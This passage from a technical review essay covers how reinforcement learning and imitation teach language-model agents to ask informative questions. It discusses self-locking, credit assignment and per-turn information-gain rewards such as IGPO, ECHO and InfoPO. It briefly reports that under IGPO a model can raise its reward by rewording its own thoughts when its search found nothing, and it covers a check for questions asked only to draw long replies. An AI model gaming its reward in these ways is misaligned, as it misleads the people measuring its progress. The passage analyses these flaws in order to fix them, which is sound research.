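The first row understates the untrained model's ability. All of its questions about films broke the required format, so it received no answers, and a third of its final answers on the circuits were malformed. Some of the improvement therefore comes from learning the required format. The trained student's results are still impressive for its size. It recovered 97% of the individual circuits, compared with 40% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the large 2025 models in the puzzles' original tests, although those tests used different prompts.

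Copying actions was enough for the circuits, where the answers to the questions are part of the final answer. It wasn't enough for the films or the words, and Li and colleagues traced the problem to how the students used the information they had. When the film student was given its teacher's questions and answers and asked only for a recommendation, it picked the user's favourite film 8.5% of the time, the same as before. When an ideal Bayesian program made the recommendation from the student's own questions, the figure rose to 30.5%. In the word game, the student failed to find the word in 155 of 400 games, but in 150 of those its guesses had already ruled out every other word. The students had learned much of how the teacher chose its questions, but not how it updated its beliefs from the answers.

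The quality of the questions also mattered. When the teacher had the same kind of belief but asked questions at random, the circuit student solved 59% of the puzzles instead of 93%, and the film student picked the best film 18% of the time instead of 35%. More accurate beliefs had mixed effects. A teacher with nearly exact beliefs improved the film student's average rank from 0.10 to 0.07, but one with exact beliefs lowered the circuit student's score to 84%. Li and colleagues suspect that this teacher's choices among equally good questions were harder to predict. They trained each student only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

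Another teacher was a larger language model, Llama 3.1 70B, restricted to legal moves. It solved just 0.2% of the circuit puzzles, and its student solved none. The student predicted its teacher's moves better than any other student that copied only actions, so poor copying doesn't explain its failure. On the films, the student's average rank was 0.43, only slightly worse than the 0.40 of the Bayesian teacher's action-copying student. This teacher supplied no written beliefs, so the study doesn't show what a student could learn from a language model's stated beliefs.

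### What the recordings have to contain

An agent can learn to seek information by copying recordings of an expert only if the expert needs the information it asks for. In a two-dimensional version of the corridor, Weihs and colleagues varied how far the teacher and the student could see. Students became nearly optimal when their teachers saw exactly as far as they did, but performed much worse when their teachers saw even slightly farther.

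When the answer requires reasoning, the recordings also have to show that reasoning in steps the student can follow. In Li and colleagues' first version of the word game, the teacher listed the remaining candidates as whole words. The student copied the layout perfectly but got the lists wrong, and solved only 22 of 100 games. Language models read text in chunks of several letters, which probably hid the spelling from the student. When the teacher spelled each candidate letter by letter, the student solved 98 of the same 100 games.

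A student that has learned one kind of inquiry may be no better at another. Li and colleagues trained students on two of the puzzles and tested them on the third, using a common format so that differences in layout wouldn't affect the results. The students solved the third puzzle no more often than the untrained model. On the circuits, their questions became less useful, and were enough to identify the circuit in 5% of games, compared with 46% for the untrained model. Training students to rank possible questions by their expected information gain didn't carry over either. Lampinen and colleagues' agents handled new causal networks, but those were variations on a single task, and the agents had practised on over a thousand structures. Two kinds of puzzle may be too few for a model to learn what they have in common, and nobody has yet shown how many would be enough.

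Recordings of an efficient expert can also lack useful failures. In Lampinen and colleagues' examples for Chinchilla, the expert tested colour, shape and texture every time. Chinchilla did worse when the expert instead stopped as soon as it found the right property, especially if texture was never the right property in the examples. The expert tested texture last, so those examples never showed it testing texture and never contained more than one failed experiment.

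Li and colleagues' word student failed to find the secret word in nine of 400 games. In seven of these, it had crossed the word off its list by mistake, and it then repeated one wrong guess until its attempts ran out. The teacher never made such a mistake, so the student had no examples of how to correct one. This resembles the error with the two boxes, since the student relied on its own faulty list as if the teacher had written it.

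Practice can supply some of these missing failures. Douglas and colleagues trained a model on experts opening a padlock with 15 switches. Ten of the settings were always the same, but the other five changed each time and only the experts knew them. The model learned to expect success once it had set the last switches, whether or not they were right. The researchers then retrained it on its own attempts, with the failed ones marked. A measure of its false confidence fell from 1.39 to 0.18, but it became only slightly better at searching, opening 17.1% of padlocks compared with 16.3% before.

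Retraining on successes can do more, as another of their examples shows. A player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, a game that starts with a heart wins half the time, and any other game loses. Among players who choose at random, two thirds of the winners started with a heart, because most players who started with a diamond chose a heart later. A model that copies the winners therefore starts with a diamond only one third of the time, although it always follows that diamond with two more. Copying winners would likewise teach a model to read the note on the wall too rarely if the people recorded often read it and then ignored it. If the diamond-and-heart model keeps playing and retrains on its own wins, it learns from the outcomes of its own actions, and the share of games it starts with a diamond rises to one half, then two thirds, then four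 fifths.

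## Why can rewarding only the final answer fail even when answers change?

When answers change from one episode to the next, an agent can't rely on memory, so looking for evidence should increase its reward. The earlier measure of this incentive was e − m, the agent's accuracy with the evidence minus its accuracy without it. But e depends on how well the agent uses evidence. Early in training, the agent may receive exactly the right reply and still guess. Then e is no higher than m, and an outcome reward doesn't favour asking. Training therefore can't improve the agent's questions until it can use the replies, but it can learn to use replies only by practising on informative ones, and it gets few of those until it asks good questions.

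A toy model illustrates the problem. Suppose each episode poses a new yes-or-no question. The agent asks for help in a share a of episodes, makes proper use of a share u of the replies, and otherwise guesses. Asking costs 0.1, so the expected reward is

0.5 + 0.5au − 0.1a

An agent that always asks and always uses the reply earns 0.9, and one that never asks earns 0.5. Gradient training changes each rate in proportion to its effect on the reward:

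- a changes at the rate 0.5u − 0.1
- u changes at the rate 0.5a

The agent learns to ask more often (raising a) only if it already uses more than a fifth of the replies (u > 0.2), and it learns to use replies more slowly when it asks less. The two rates of change add up to 0.5 × (a + u − 0.2). If a and u start low and training moves both at equal speed, their sum grows if it starts above 0.2 and shrinks if it starts below.

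An agent that starts with a = 0.05 and u = 0.10 stops asking by the time u reaches 0.11 and learns nothing more. One that starts with a = 0.10 and u = 0.15 asks slightly less until u passes 0.2, and then both rates climb to 1. If asking is free, there is no threshold, but learning still starts slowly. At u = 0.01, the incentive to ask is a hundredth of what it would be if the agent used every reply, and random variation in the reward could easily hide it. A real network doesn't adjust two separate numbers at equal speed, so the 0.2 threshold applies only to this model.

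### Learning to use facts before finding them

*Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* calls this a chicken-and-egg problem and illustrates it with a robot chef in an unfamiliar kitchen. Finding the ingredients is useful only if the robot can cook with them, but it can't practise cooking until it finds them. The first episode of each trial is reserved for gathering information. If the robot looks in the right cupboards during that episode but ruins the meal in a later one, ordinary training makes it less likely to look in those cupboards again.

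The paper's method, DREAM, trains the two skills on separate objectives. It requires an identification number μ for each training problem, such as each kitchen. One network turns this number into a code z, and the policy for doing the task receives z in place of anything learned by exploring. The policy can thus learn to cook in kitchen 12 by memorising where that kitchen keeps its ingredients. Training maximises

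expected task reward − λ × I(z; μ)

where I(z; μ) is the number of bits that z reveals about which problem it is. The penalty encourages z to keep the location of the ingredients and drop the colour of the walls.

A second policy learns to explore. A decoder q predicts z from the exploration so far, and each step earns

log q(z | hₜ₊₁) − log q(z | hₜ) − c

where hₜ is the history before the step, hₜ₊₁ is the history after it, and c is a small penalty for taking a step. Like Bachman and colleagues' intrinsic reward, this pays for information, but only for information that the task requires, so it would not lead the doctor to order the strain test. It also doesn't depend on whether the cooking goes well. In a new kitchen, the agent explores first, the decoder converts what it saw into a code, and the task policy already knows how to use such codes.

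The researchers proved that the best solution to these two objectives is also the best solution to the original problem, if the networks are flexible enough and the first episode is long enough to find everything relevant. They also analysed a simple case in which each episode is a single choice. One action reveals which problem the agent faces, and each problem has one action that earns a reward. Until the agent learns to use the information, ordinary training undervalues the revealing action, and the agent tries it only occasionally by chance. Ordinary training therefore needs more episodes than DREAM, by a factor at least proportional to the number of actions times the number of problems.

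In one experiment, four coloured buses each went to a different possible destination, and the routes changed between problems. DREAM learned to try the coloured buses during the first episode and to ignore grey ones that led nowhere useful. When there was a map, it went to read it. Methods that trained both skills on the final reward did no better than an agent that never explored. Without the penalty on z, DREAM wasted its first episode on the grey buses.

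In another experiment, the agent saw a three-dimensional scene and had to walk around a barrier to read a sign naming a colour. Collecting the object of that colour earned 1 point, and collecting a wrong one lost 1. Only DREAM learned to read the sign. The other trained agents avoided all the objects, because without reading the sign they risked losing a point. However, these tests had few variations. The sign could name only three colours, and a cooking test held out just one of 64 kitchens to check whether the skill carried over.

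### A camera that serves an arm

*Learning to Look* (Dass, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar division to robots. One policy controls the arm, and another controls the camera or whatever else the robot uses to find information. The researchers first train the arm policy to copy human demonstrations, giving it the information it needs, such as which drink to serve. Because the arm policy has the same information as the demonstrator, copying doesn't produce the imitation gap described earlier.

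The camera policy then learns by reinforcement, along with a network that interprets its images. At each step, the training program compares what the arm would do given the camera's information with what it would do given the truth. The reward is

α − β × (distance between the two choices of action)

where α and β are constants. The camera policy earns more when it supplies information that leads the arm to the right next move. Once the robot is in use, nobody supplies the truth. It therefore runs several versions of the interpreting network on the same image. If they would lead the arm to act differently, the camera keeps looking, and if they roughly agree, the arm moves.

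In one simulated task, the robot had to look behind a wall to see which block to pick up, then look at another table to learn where to put it. The robot succeeded in about 48 of 50 trials. A single policy trained by reinforcement learning to control both camera and arm rarely used the camera, and consistently succeeded only in the first stage of the longer simulated tasks. This policy had no human demonstrations to learn from, so its failure could have several causes.

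A more informative comparison kept the trained arm and rewarded the camera policy for completing stages of the task. This policy did nearly as well on each stage of a cooking task, but its failures added up over the whole task, and it fell further behind on other tasks. The arm could already use the information, so the circular dependence can't explain the result. Rare rewards make it hard to learn where to look even when the rest of the agent works well.

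Dass and colleagues tested real robots only ten times per task. Their method also requires the true fact during training and works best when the two policies control different parts of the robot. A language model usually uses the same network to ask questions and interpret the replies, so it lacks this natural division.

### Information self-locking in language models

*On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks for the same circular dependence in language models. The paper uses *information self-locking* to mean that a model asks uninformative questions and makes poor use of the replies, while training on the outcome corrects neither weakness. Detecting this required measuring the two skills separately.

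In the film task, a simulated user gives hidden weights to film attributes. The model names two films and two or three attributes, learns which film the user prefers, judging by those attributes alone, and revises its estimate of the weights. None of the weights is negative, so if one film is better on every attribute in the question, the answer is obvious and the model learns nothing from it. In the medical task, the model reads a short description of a case, questions a simulated patient and chooses among four possible answers.

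| Task | Measure of query selection | Measure of belief tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Films | Whether each film is better on at least one of the chosen attributes | Change in the similarity between the estimated and true weights |
| Medicine | Number of new clinical facts in the reply | Change in the right answer's lead over its strongest rival |

When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on outcome rewards, its reward rose on both tasks, but its belief tracking improved only slightly and its query selection stagnated or got worse. They then kept the model's questions but had a better interpreter, either a hand-written rule or a leading language model, process the replies. The link between informative questions and high rewards became much stronger. The model had therefore been asking some useful questions without benefiting from the replies, so training did little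 to reinforce those questions.

Another experiment replaced every reply from the patient with "Unknown".

| Accuracy on the medical task | Real replies | Every reply "Unknown" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.25% | 30.5% | 10.75 points |
| After training | 61% | 55.5% | 5.5 points |

Training raised accuracy by about 20 points, but the contribution of the patient's replies fell by half. The model had become better at answering from the opening description and options. It also kept its first judgement more often, as a measure of this consistency rose from 78.7 to 92.8. Before training, part of the drop in accuracy when the patient never answered may have come from the model's lack of practice with such conversations. But that can't explain how the trained model reached 55.5% accuracy without any answers from the patient.

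### How strong is the lock?

Zou and colleagues also analysed the problem mathematically. Let I measure query selection, defined as the average rise in confidence in the truth that an ideal Bayesian reasoner would achieve with the model's way of choosing queries. Let C measure belief tracking, defined as the average sum of the model's own steps towards the truth during an episode. If both are low, the improvements from one training step of size η satisfy, to a close approximation,

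- gain in I ≤ η × αC
- gain in C ≤ η × (β₁I + β₂C)

where α, β₁ and β₂ are positive constants that depend on the problem. The formulas have the same structure as the toy model when asking is free. Weak belief tracking limits how fast query selection can improve, and weak query selection slows belief tracking. The proof takes the hidden state as fixed and assumes that a given query always gets the same reply. It also assumes that:

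- the expected reward depends smoothly on the model's final confidence in the truth;
- the gradients have a fixed upper limit;
- the average harm from bad belief updates doesn't depend on the query;
- the expected benefit of any one reply is at most a fixed multiple of C;
- the information still available from any belief the model reaches is at most a fixed multiple of I;
- a small difference in confidence now leads to at most a proportionate difference later.

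Some of these assumptions are strong. A confusing reply could well mislead a model more than a clear one. Limiting the benefit of each reply to a multiple of C also comes close to assuming the conclusion, because it rules out a lucky question whose answer is so plain that even a weak model understands it. Finding such a question might be what gets a real model to start learning.

"Locking" may also be too strong a word for the result. The theorem limits the speed of improvement, but growth in proportion to the current level can still become fast eventually. The minimum number of steps to escape rises only with the logarithm of how far the model starts below the threshold. But a training run may end before the improvement becomes noticeable. Zou and colleagues trained most of their models for 100 to 200 steps. Self-locking also appeared with newer algorithms that compare several attempts at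 the same problem.

### Moving credit within an episode

The proposed remedy, AREW, labels individual steps as good or bad and changes how much credit each receives. A medical question is good if it is new and the patient reveals something in reply, and bad if it is a repeat or the patient can't answer. AREW also labels belief updates. In the film task, an update is good if it brings the estimate closer to the true weights, which the developer knows during training.

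AREW replaces the policy gradient's usual multiplier, R − V(h), with

R − V(h) + λu

If an episode has P good steps and N bad ones, u is 1/P for each good step and −1/N for each bad one. With three good questions and one bad one, each good question gets 1/3 and the bad one gets −1. The additions cancel out over the episode, so the method only shifts credit from bad steps to good ones, and the reward itself stays the same. The researchers prove that, to a first approximation, the extra improvement in query selection is proportional to

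2 × accuracy of the labels − 1

where accuracy counts the most influential steps more heavily. Labels therefore help if they are right more than half the time.

The scores below are for Qwen2.5-7B, on a scale from 0 to 100. In the troubleshooting tasks, the model has to find the cause of a customer's technical problem.

| Task | Before training | Outcome reward only | With labels for queries | With labels for queries and beliefs |
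|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films, two attributes per question | 15.0 | 24.0 | 46.0 | 49.3 |
| Films, three attributes per question | 10.0 | 18.3 | 32.0 | 80.3 |
| Films, all eight attributes | 2.7 | 30.5 | 39.6 | 47.9 |
| Films, all six attributes | 4.2 | 32.0 | 42.1 | 44.5 |
| Medicine | 39.0 | 50.5 | 57.3 | 61.3 |
| Easier troubleshooting | 24.3 | 37.3 | 43.7 | 41.0 |
| Harder troubleshooting | 13.3 | 21.3 | 36.0 | 42.3 |

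The largest gain was on films with three attributes, where labels for queries alone raised the score from 18.3 to 32 and labels for both skills raised it to 80.3. Llama 3.1 8B had a similar overall gain on that task, from 11 to 77.7. With eight attributes, however, labels for queries raised Llama's score by only 0.4 points, and on easier troubleshooting, adding labels for beliefs lowered Qwen's score. The medical table gives 50.5% for outcome training, but the "Unknown" experiment started from 61%, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

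Higher scores alone don't show that the questions improved. On the three-attribute task, the measure of query selection rose from 0.05 to 0.83, but the labels directly encouraged questions that scored well on it. GPT-5, as a separate judge, also rated the questions much higher, at 0.67 compared with 0.18 before. On the medical task, its rating of the questions rose only from 0.28 to 0.34, while its rating of belief tracking nearly doubled, so most of the gain there may come from better use of the replies.

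To see what unreliable labels would do, the researchers flipped some at random.

| Share of labels flipped | Films, three attributes | Harder troubleshooting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.3 | 36.0 |
| 10% | 40.0 | 30.3 |
| 20% | 65.0 | 29.0 |
| 30% | 31.3 | 27.6 |
| 40% | 22.3 | 30.6 |
| 50% | 30.3 | 23.3 |
| Outcome reward only | 18.3 | 21.3 |

Zou and colleagues conclude that AREW tolerates noise, since every score is above the outcome-only baseline. But flipping a tenth of the labels halved the film score, while flipping a fifth lowered it less. When half the labels are wrong, they carry no information and the formula predicts no benefit, yet the film score was still 12 points above the baseline. Results seem to vary a lot between runs, so luck may have contributed to the 80.3, though Llama's result makes it unlikely that luck explains most of the gain.

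How the training uses the labels also matters. When the researchers added accurate labels directly to the reward, the film score was 73.7, not far below AREW's. When a fifth of the labels were flipped, that score fell to 32.3, while AREW scored 65.

AREW also helped in a simulated telecom help desk, where both the agent and the customer could carry out repairs. With outcome rewards alone, a 14-billion-parameter model increasingly guided the customer through repairs and used its own tools less. This solved some problems but left it weak on those that required its own tools. After 70 training steps, its average reward was 0.20, compared with 0.50 for a model trained with AREW.

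An outcome reward can also penalise good questions when the rest of the episode goes badly. *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) considers a model that starts well, loses track of what it knows and then repeats itself until it fails. Training attributes the failure to the whole episode. The paper shows that the early questions receive negative credit on average if the unproductive ending is long enough compared with the useful beginning. Stopping training episodes when progress stalls, for example when the model repeats queries, improved results by up to 30 points across five tasks.

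### Search agents trained on correct answers

Web-search agents seem to contradict this, since developers have trained several of them, starting with early examples like Search-R1, largely on whether the final answer is right. *InfoAgent* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on 14,000 search transcripts from o3, a more capable OpenAI model, then applied reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. On BrowseComp's difficult search questions, the model scored 1% at the start, 4.7% after fine-tuning and 15.3% after reinforcement learning. That was low even for 2025, when o3 scored 50.9%, but the outcome reward had more than tripled the fine-tuned model's accuracy.

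InfoAgent therefore shows that an outcome reward can improve a search agent that has already seen examples of good searching. The researchers also ran shorter training with either this preparation or the search tool changed, to find out how much each mattered. Xbench-DS is another set of search questions.

| Training | BrowseComp accuracy | Tool calls per BrowseComp question | Xbench-DS accuracy |
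|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward without fine-tuning | 3.0% | 9.7 | 33.3% |
| Fine-tuning, then outcome reward | 10.0% | 33.5 | 35.3% |
| The same with a basic Wikipedia search tool | 1.0% | 18.1 | 8.0% |

Without fine-tuning, the model searched less and repeated its queries more often. The fine-tuned model repeated fewer queries as reinforcement learning went on, which suggests the outcome reward improved its choice of queries as well as its answers. On Xbench-DS, however, skipping fine-tuning lowered the score by only two points. Fine-tuning the model to copy examples seems to matter most when the answer requires a long search.

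The search tool made a larger difference. The basic version retrieved passages from a fixed copy of Wikipedia, while InfoAgent's own tool searched the web and summarised the relevant parts of each page. Some of the difference in the table comes from using the poorer tool during the test. A model trained with the Wikipedia tool but tested with InfoAgent's scored 6.7% on BrowseComp, still below the 10% scored by the model trained and tested with InfoAgent's tool.

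Zhang and colleagues also tried giving partial credit to failed episodes in which the agent had found some of the people, places or things needed for the answer. This bonus didn't improve BrowseComp accuracy, which was 15.3% without it and 14.5 to 15.1% with it. They suggest that the training questions may have been easy enough for the correctness reward to teach most of the necessary skills, or that the bonus may have failed because it went to the whole episode without identifying the step that found something useful. AREW labels individual steps, so its results make the second explanation plausible, but no experiment has tested the two explanations against each other.

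These agents probably avoid self-locking because they begin with both skills, which means a and u start high in the toy model. Fine-tuning had already taught InfoAgent to make long searches. For reinforcement learning, the researchers kept only questions that it answered correctly 25% to 75% of the time, so every training question produced some successes to learn from. Zou and colleagues, by contrast, started from general-purpose models that scored as low as 2.7 on their film tasks.

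The replies also differ in how easy they are to use. A web page may state the needed fact outright, and a language model has had extensive practice at reading. A reply that a user prefers one film to another on three attributes helps only if the model can work out how to revise several numbers. Finding the fact stated outright on a web page is also the sort of lucky discovery that the self-locking theorem rules out. Neither study penalized queries, so a query penalty can't explain the contrast.

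The two studies used different models, tasks and tools, so comparing them can't show which difference matters most. Search agents may also have this problem. Zou and colleagues cite *Beyond Outcome Reward* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which found that training search agents only on outcomes produced systematic faults in how they searched, which eventually made their answers worse.

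## Which rewards for single questions teach language models to ask well?

Zou and colleagues address self-locking by labelling each question as good or bad. Other methods from 2025 and 2026 instead score each question by how many possibilities its reply rules out or how far the reply changes a model's predictions. Most of them build on *group-relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), an algorithm that many developers use to train language models as agents.

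### Equal credit for every question

GRPO has the model make several attempts at the same task and compares the results. If attempt i earns reward Rᵢ, every word the model wrote in that attempt receives the credit

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

GRPO uses the group mean in place of V(h), the predicted reward in the policy gradient given earlier, so it doesn't need a second network to compute V(h).

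In an example from *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026), a user asks for a company's operating loss carryforward, but the table lists one figure for 2018 and another for 2019. Suppose a model makes four attempts at this request. In the first, it asks which year the user means, then reads the wrong row and fails. In the second, it asks "Could you provide more context?", learns nothing and happens to guess the right year. In the other two, it guesses wrongly without asking. The rewards are 0, 1, 0 and 0. Subtracting their mean (0.25) and dividing by their standard deviation (0.5) gives the useless question a credit of 1.5 and the useful one −0.5, the same as not asking.

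Over enough groups, the useful question should earn more credit on average, because it makes success more likely. But the difference may take a long time to show, and a group contributes nothing if its attempts all fail or all succeed, because every reward then equals the mean and every credit is zero. In *InfoPO*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that early in the training of a 7-billion-parameter model, the attempts earned identical rewards in 31% of groups on a programming task and in 76% on long customer-service tasks.

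### Counting eliminated possibilities

The most direct way to score a question is to count what its reply rules out. *ECHO* (Nath, Anindho and Krishnaswamy, 2026) proposes such a method and supports it with a two-part theorem.

The first part concerns agents that ignore what they learn. In the proof, an agent must uncover a hidden string of d binary digits. Its first action can reveal the first digit. After that, it sees the next digit only if its action matches the digit it has just seen. An agent that uses the replies always succeeds. An agent that knows only which turn it is has to guess from the second turn on, so its chance of success is at most 2^(1−d), or 1 in 512 for ten digits. But a language model has the replies in its context, so this part doesn't show that GRPO will produce an agent that ignores them.

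The second part is about credit. Let A be the true advantage of a question, meaning how much better it was than the agent's average choice given its belief at the time. Let G be the total reward for the episode. If training calculates the credit φ(G) from the total alone, then whatever the formula,

average of (φ(G) − A)² ≥ average of Var(A | G)

The right-hand side is positive whenever episodes with the same total contain questions of different worth. The theorem applies to the credit for one question in one episode. Much of the error averages out over many episodes, which is why policy gradient methods can learn from totals. The theorem helps explain why such learning is slow, but doesn't prove that it must fail.

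ECHO compares attempts turn by turn. To credit the third question in an attempt, for example, it takes that question's reward, subtracts the group's average reward for third questions, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's third-question rewards. The comparison is approximate, as Nath and colleagues acknowledge, because by the third turn the attempts have usually led to different beliefs.

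They tested the method on a number-guessing game. The agent has ten turns to find a secret number, between 1 and 100 in training and up to 200 in the test. On each turn it puts a question to one of five clue-holders, which cover different properties, such as whether the number is even or what range it lies in. A language model that knows the number supplies the answers. If n candidates remain before a question and n′ after it, the main part of the reward is

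(n − n′) ÷ n

If the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes for a share p of the candidates, the expected reward is 2p(1 − p). This is highest when p is one half, so the reward favours questions that split the candidates in half, as expected information gain does. The agent also receives small rewards for new questions and for choosing a suitable clue-holder, a penalty for repeats, and a bonus for finding the number quickly.

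The researchers trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model with ECHO and with GRPO. Both versions used the same rewards, but GRPO added them up over each episode before assigning credit.

| Player | Games solved | New questions that eliminated nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 8.0% | 38.6% |
| After GRPO | 14.7% | 39.2% |
| After ECHO | 45.3% | 18.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, without training on the game | 43.1% | 25.4% |

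GRPO raised the success rate without reducing the share of wasted questions. ECHO halved that share and led the model towards binary search, with questions about ranges making up 61% of its turns, compared with 23% after GRPO. The ECHO model also recovered better from wasted questions, solving 32% of the games that included at least one, compared with 9% after GRPO. Written reasoning did not bring a similar improvement, as GPT-4o solved about a quarter of the games whether or not the researchers made it write out its thoughts before each question.

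This is good evidence that credit for single turns can matter a great deal, because nothing else differed between the two training runs. It is weaker evidence about inquiry in general, because a program updated the list of remaining candidates after each reply and put it in the model's prompt. The model had to choose questions but never had to track which candidates remained. Even with this help, the trained model was far from ideal, since a player who could halve the range each time would need at most eight questions for 200 numbers.

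The score also depends on replies that rule out possibilities for certain. The doctor's illness test is sometimes wrong, so it never eliminates either illness and would score zero. Nath and colleagues also trained an agent for a building game, but there the main reward was for good moves and each clarifying question reduced the reward by 0.05, so we can learn little from the result about how to reward questions.

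### The model's own probability of the right answer

Most real questions don't come with a list of candidates. If the developer knows the right answer, training can instead measure how much more probable that answer becomes. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization*, apply this to web-search agents. Their method, IGPO, rewards turn t with

rₜ = log π(y | hₜ) − log π(y | hₜ₋₁)

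where y is the right answer, hₜ is the dialogue up to and including turn t, and π is the model being trained. The calculation averages the logarithm over the pieces of text in the answer, so that long answers don't count for more. Bachman and colleagues rewarded predictions of a whole scene in much the same way, but IGPO counts only progress towards the answer.

The doctor's tests show why this score is sensible. Suppose the patient has illness X. A correct test result raises the probability of X from 0.5 to 0.8, which scores 0.68 bits. A wrong result lowers it to 0.2, which scores −1.32 bits. Since the test is right 80% of the time, the average score is 0.278 bits, which equals the test's expected information gain. The strain test scores zero because it leaves the probability of X unchanged. The average score equals the expected information gain only if the model's probabilities are accurate,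 and even then a good question gets a negative score when the reply is misleading.

IGPO rescales these rewards within each group, then credits each turn with its own reward plus all later ones in the same attempt. A search that reveals nothing by itself but makes the next one possible can therefore receive credit, as the test for the first of the two blood markers should. ECHO does not credit such delayed benefits.

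The researchers trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 and averaged their scores over seven sets of questions. The scores, from 0 to 100, measure how much an answer's words overlap with those of the correct answer.

| Reward | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only (GRPO) | 32.3 | 51.9 |
| Rise in probability only | 34.6 | 53.5 |
| Both | 48.9 | 60.2 |

The two rewards worked much better together than either did alone. The extra computation added less than 0.02% to the time for a training step, because the program attaches several copies of the right answer to the finished dialogue and scores every turn in one pass.

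One weakness is that the dialogue includes the model's own words. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models*, point out that a model can raise its score by rewording a thought or mentioning a likely answer, even if its search found nothing. Their method, ECA, scores the right answer from a prompt containing only the question and the documents found so far. A search that returns no new documents can't earn a positive score, even if a later search succeeds.

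Compared with matched GRPO training, ECA raised the share of questions answered exactly right by 1.03 percentage points in a 3-billion-parameter model and 4.80 points in a 7-billion-parameter one. IGPO's gains over GRPO were larger, and the smaller model improved more. The studies used different search tools and measures and did not compare the two methods directly, so it isn't clear how much of IGPO's gain, if any, came from rewording.

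A rise in probability also doesn't guarantee a right answer. In *CIGPO* (2026), which uses a similar reward, the average total gain was 4.06 for attempts that ended in a right answer and 2.10 for those that ended in a wrong one. It was 2.97 for attempts whose final answer broke the required format, so some of them had probably found good evidence but failed to report it properly. *CIGPO* warns that high gains may simply reflect easier questions.

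### Changes in the next action

Kong and colleagues' method, InfoPO, doesn't use the right answer to score a question. Suppose a user writes "book me a flight next week", the agent asks where from, and the user says Boston. The agent then searches for flights from Boston, which it would have been unlikely to do without the reply. InfoPO rewards the question with

rₜ = log π(aₜ₊₁ | hₜ, oₜ) − log π(aₜ₊₁ | hₜ, no reply)

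Here hₜ is the dialogue up to and including the question, oₜ is the reply, and aₜ₊₁ is the agent's next action. For the second term, the program replaces the reply with "No information found" and recalculates the probability of that same action. As in IGPO, it averages over the pieces of text.

Kong and colleagues prove that the expected reward equals the information that the reply carries about the next action. Their proof compares the agent's behaviour after the actual reply with its average behaviour over all possible replies. In practice, the calculation uses the placeholder instead of that average, so the equality holds only to the extent that the model treats the placeholder like an average reply.

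They also prove that an agent can't reliably identify the user's intention without accumulating enough of this reward. To distinguish 16 equally likely intentions with certainty, for example, it needs at least 4 bits. But that much information isn't always enough, because a reply can change the agent's next action without improving it. A reply that tells the doctor the strain may change what the doctor writes in the notes without changing the diagnosis.

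InfoPO therefore keeps the reward for the final result and adjusts the weight of the question score. The weight is highest when all attempts at a task earn the same result, in which case GRPO alone would learn nothing, and falls as the results differ more. On the programming task, where a simulated colleague knows the requirements, InfoPO raised Qwen2.5-7B's completion rate from 14.0% to 42.6%, compared with 35.2% for the best competing training method. Without the reward for the final result, the model reached 34.2%, and its average over all the tasks in the study was only slightly better than before training.

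The researchers also checked whether the model had learned to ask vague questions that bring long replies. In the highest-scoring tenth of turns, 59% were questions about a specific missing detail and 12% were general open questions. With a fixed weight on the question score, general questions became much more common and the conversations got longer. The scoring takes more computation than IGPO's and made training take about 1.6 times as long on average.

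InfoPO and IGPO are vulnerable to the same problem as self-locking. If the model ignores a useful reply, its next action and its probability of the right answer won't change, so the question that prompted the reply gets no reward.

### A frozen model as the judge

One way to avoid this is to have a different model judge the reply. In *TIPS*, a teacher model calculates how much each turn of a search raises the likelihood of the right answer. This increased the average number of exact answers from a 7-billion-parameter model by 11.8% relative to PPO, an older training algorithm.

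Li, Wu and Meng use a frozen model, which stays the same while the agent learns. Their method, CIGAsk, scores each clarifying question by

IG = log P_ref(y | dialogue with the reply) − log P_ref(y | dialogue without the reply)

where P_ref is the probability the frozen model gives to an answer and y is the right answer. If the user's reply quadruples that probability, the score is 2 bits. The agent's own words are the same in both terms, so the score measures the effect of the reply alone. An agent that can't yet use the reply still gets credit for the question, as long as the frozen model can. Before adding the score to the other rewards, the program limits extreme values and multiplies the rest by 0.3.

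This score can only compare questions the agent asks, so an agent that never asks gets no reward from it and no incentive to start asking. CIGAsk therefore adds a separate reward for the decision to ask.

| Request | Agent asks | Agent doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

The main test used PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables and text. About 16% of the questions are ambiguous. GPT-4o played the user and was given the user's intended meaning. It was instructed never to mention a figure, to supply only the detail the agent asked for, and to push back if the agent's question was vague. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on about 1,300 example conversations that included clarifying questions. The answer scores below again measure overlap with the right answer, from 0 to 100.

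| Training or instructions | Answer score | Score when it had asked | Asked on ambiguous requests | Asked on clear requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told to answer at once | 31.2 | – | 0% | 0% |
| Told always to ask first | 17.7 | 17.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Told to reason, then ask or answer | 48.1 | 41.8 | 33% | 41% |
| Fine-tuned on examples | 58.1 | – | 0% | 0% |
| Then rewarded for the answer only | 68.3 | 65.7 | 9% | 4% |
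| Answer and question score | 73.6 | 73.3 | 17% | 4% |
| Answer and reward for when to ask | 74.4 | 70.0 | 76% | 17% |
| All three rewards | 79.5 | 76.8 | 87% | 26% |

The fine-tuned model had seen examples of clarifying questions but asked none, even when a request was ambiguous. Reinforcement learning with all three rewards raised the rate of asking to 87%, mostly because of the reward for when to ask. The question score did more to improve the answers that followed a question. Without the reward for when to ask, the model's questions also failed about twice as often. It sometimes answered its own question or restated the request instead of asking anything.

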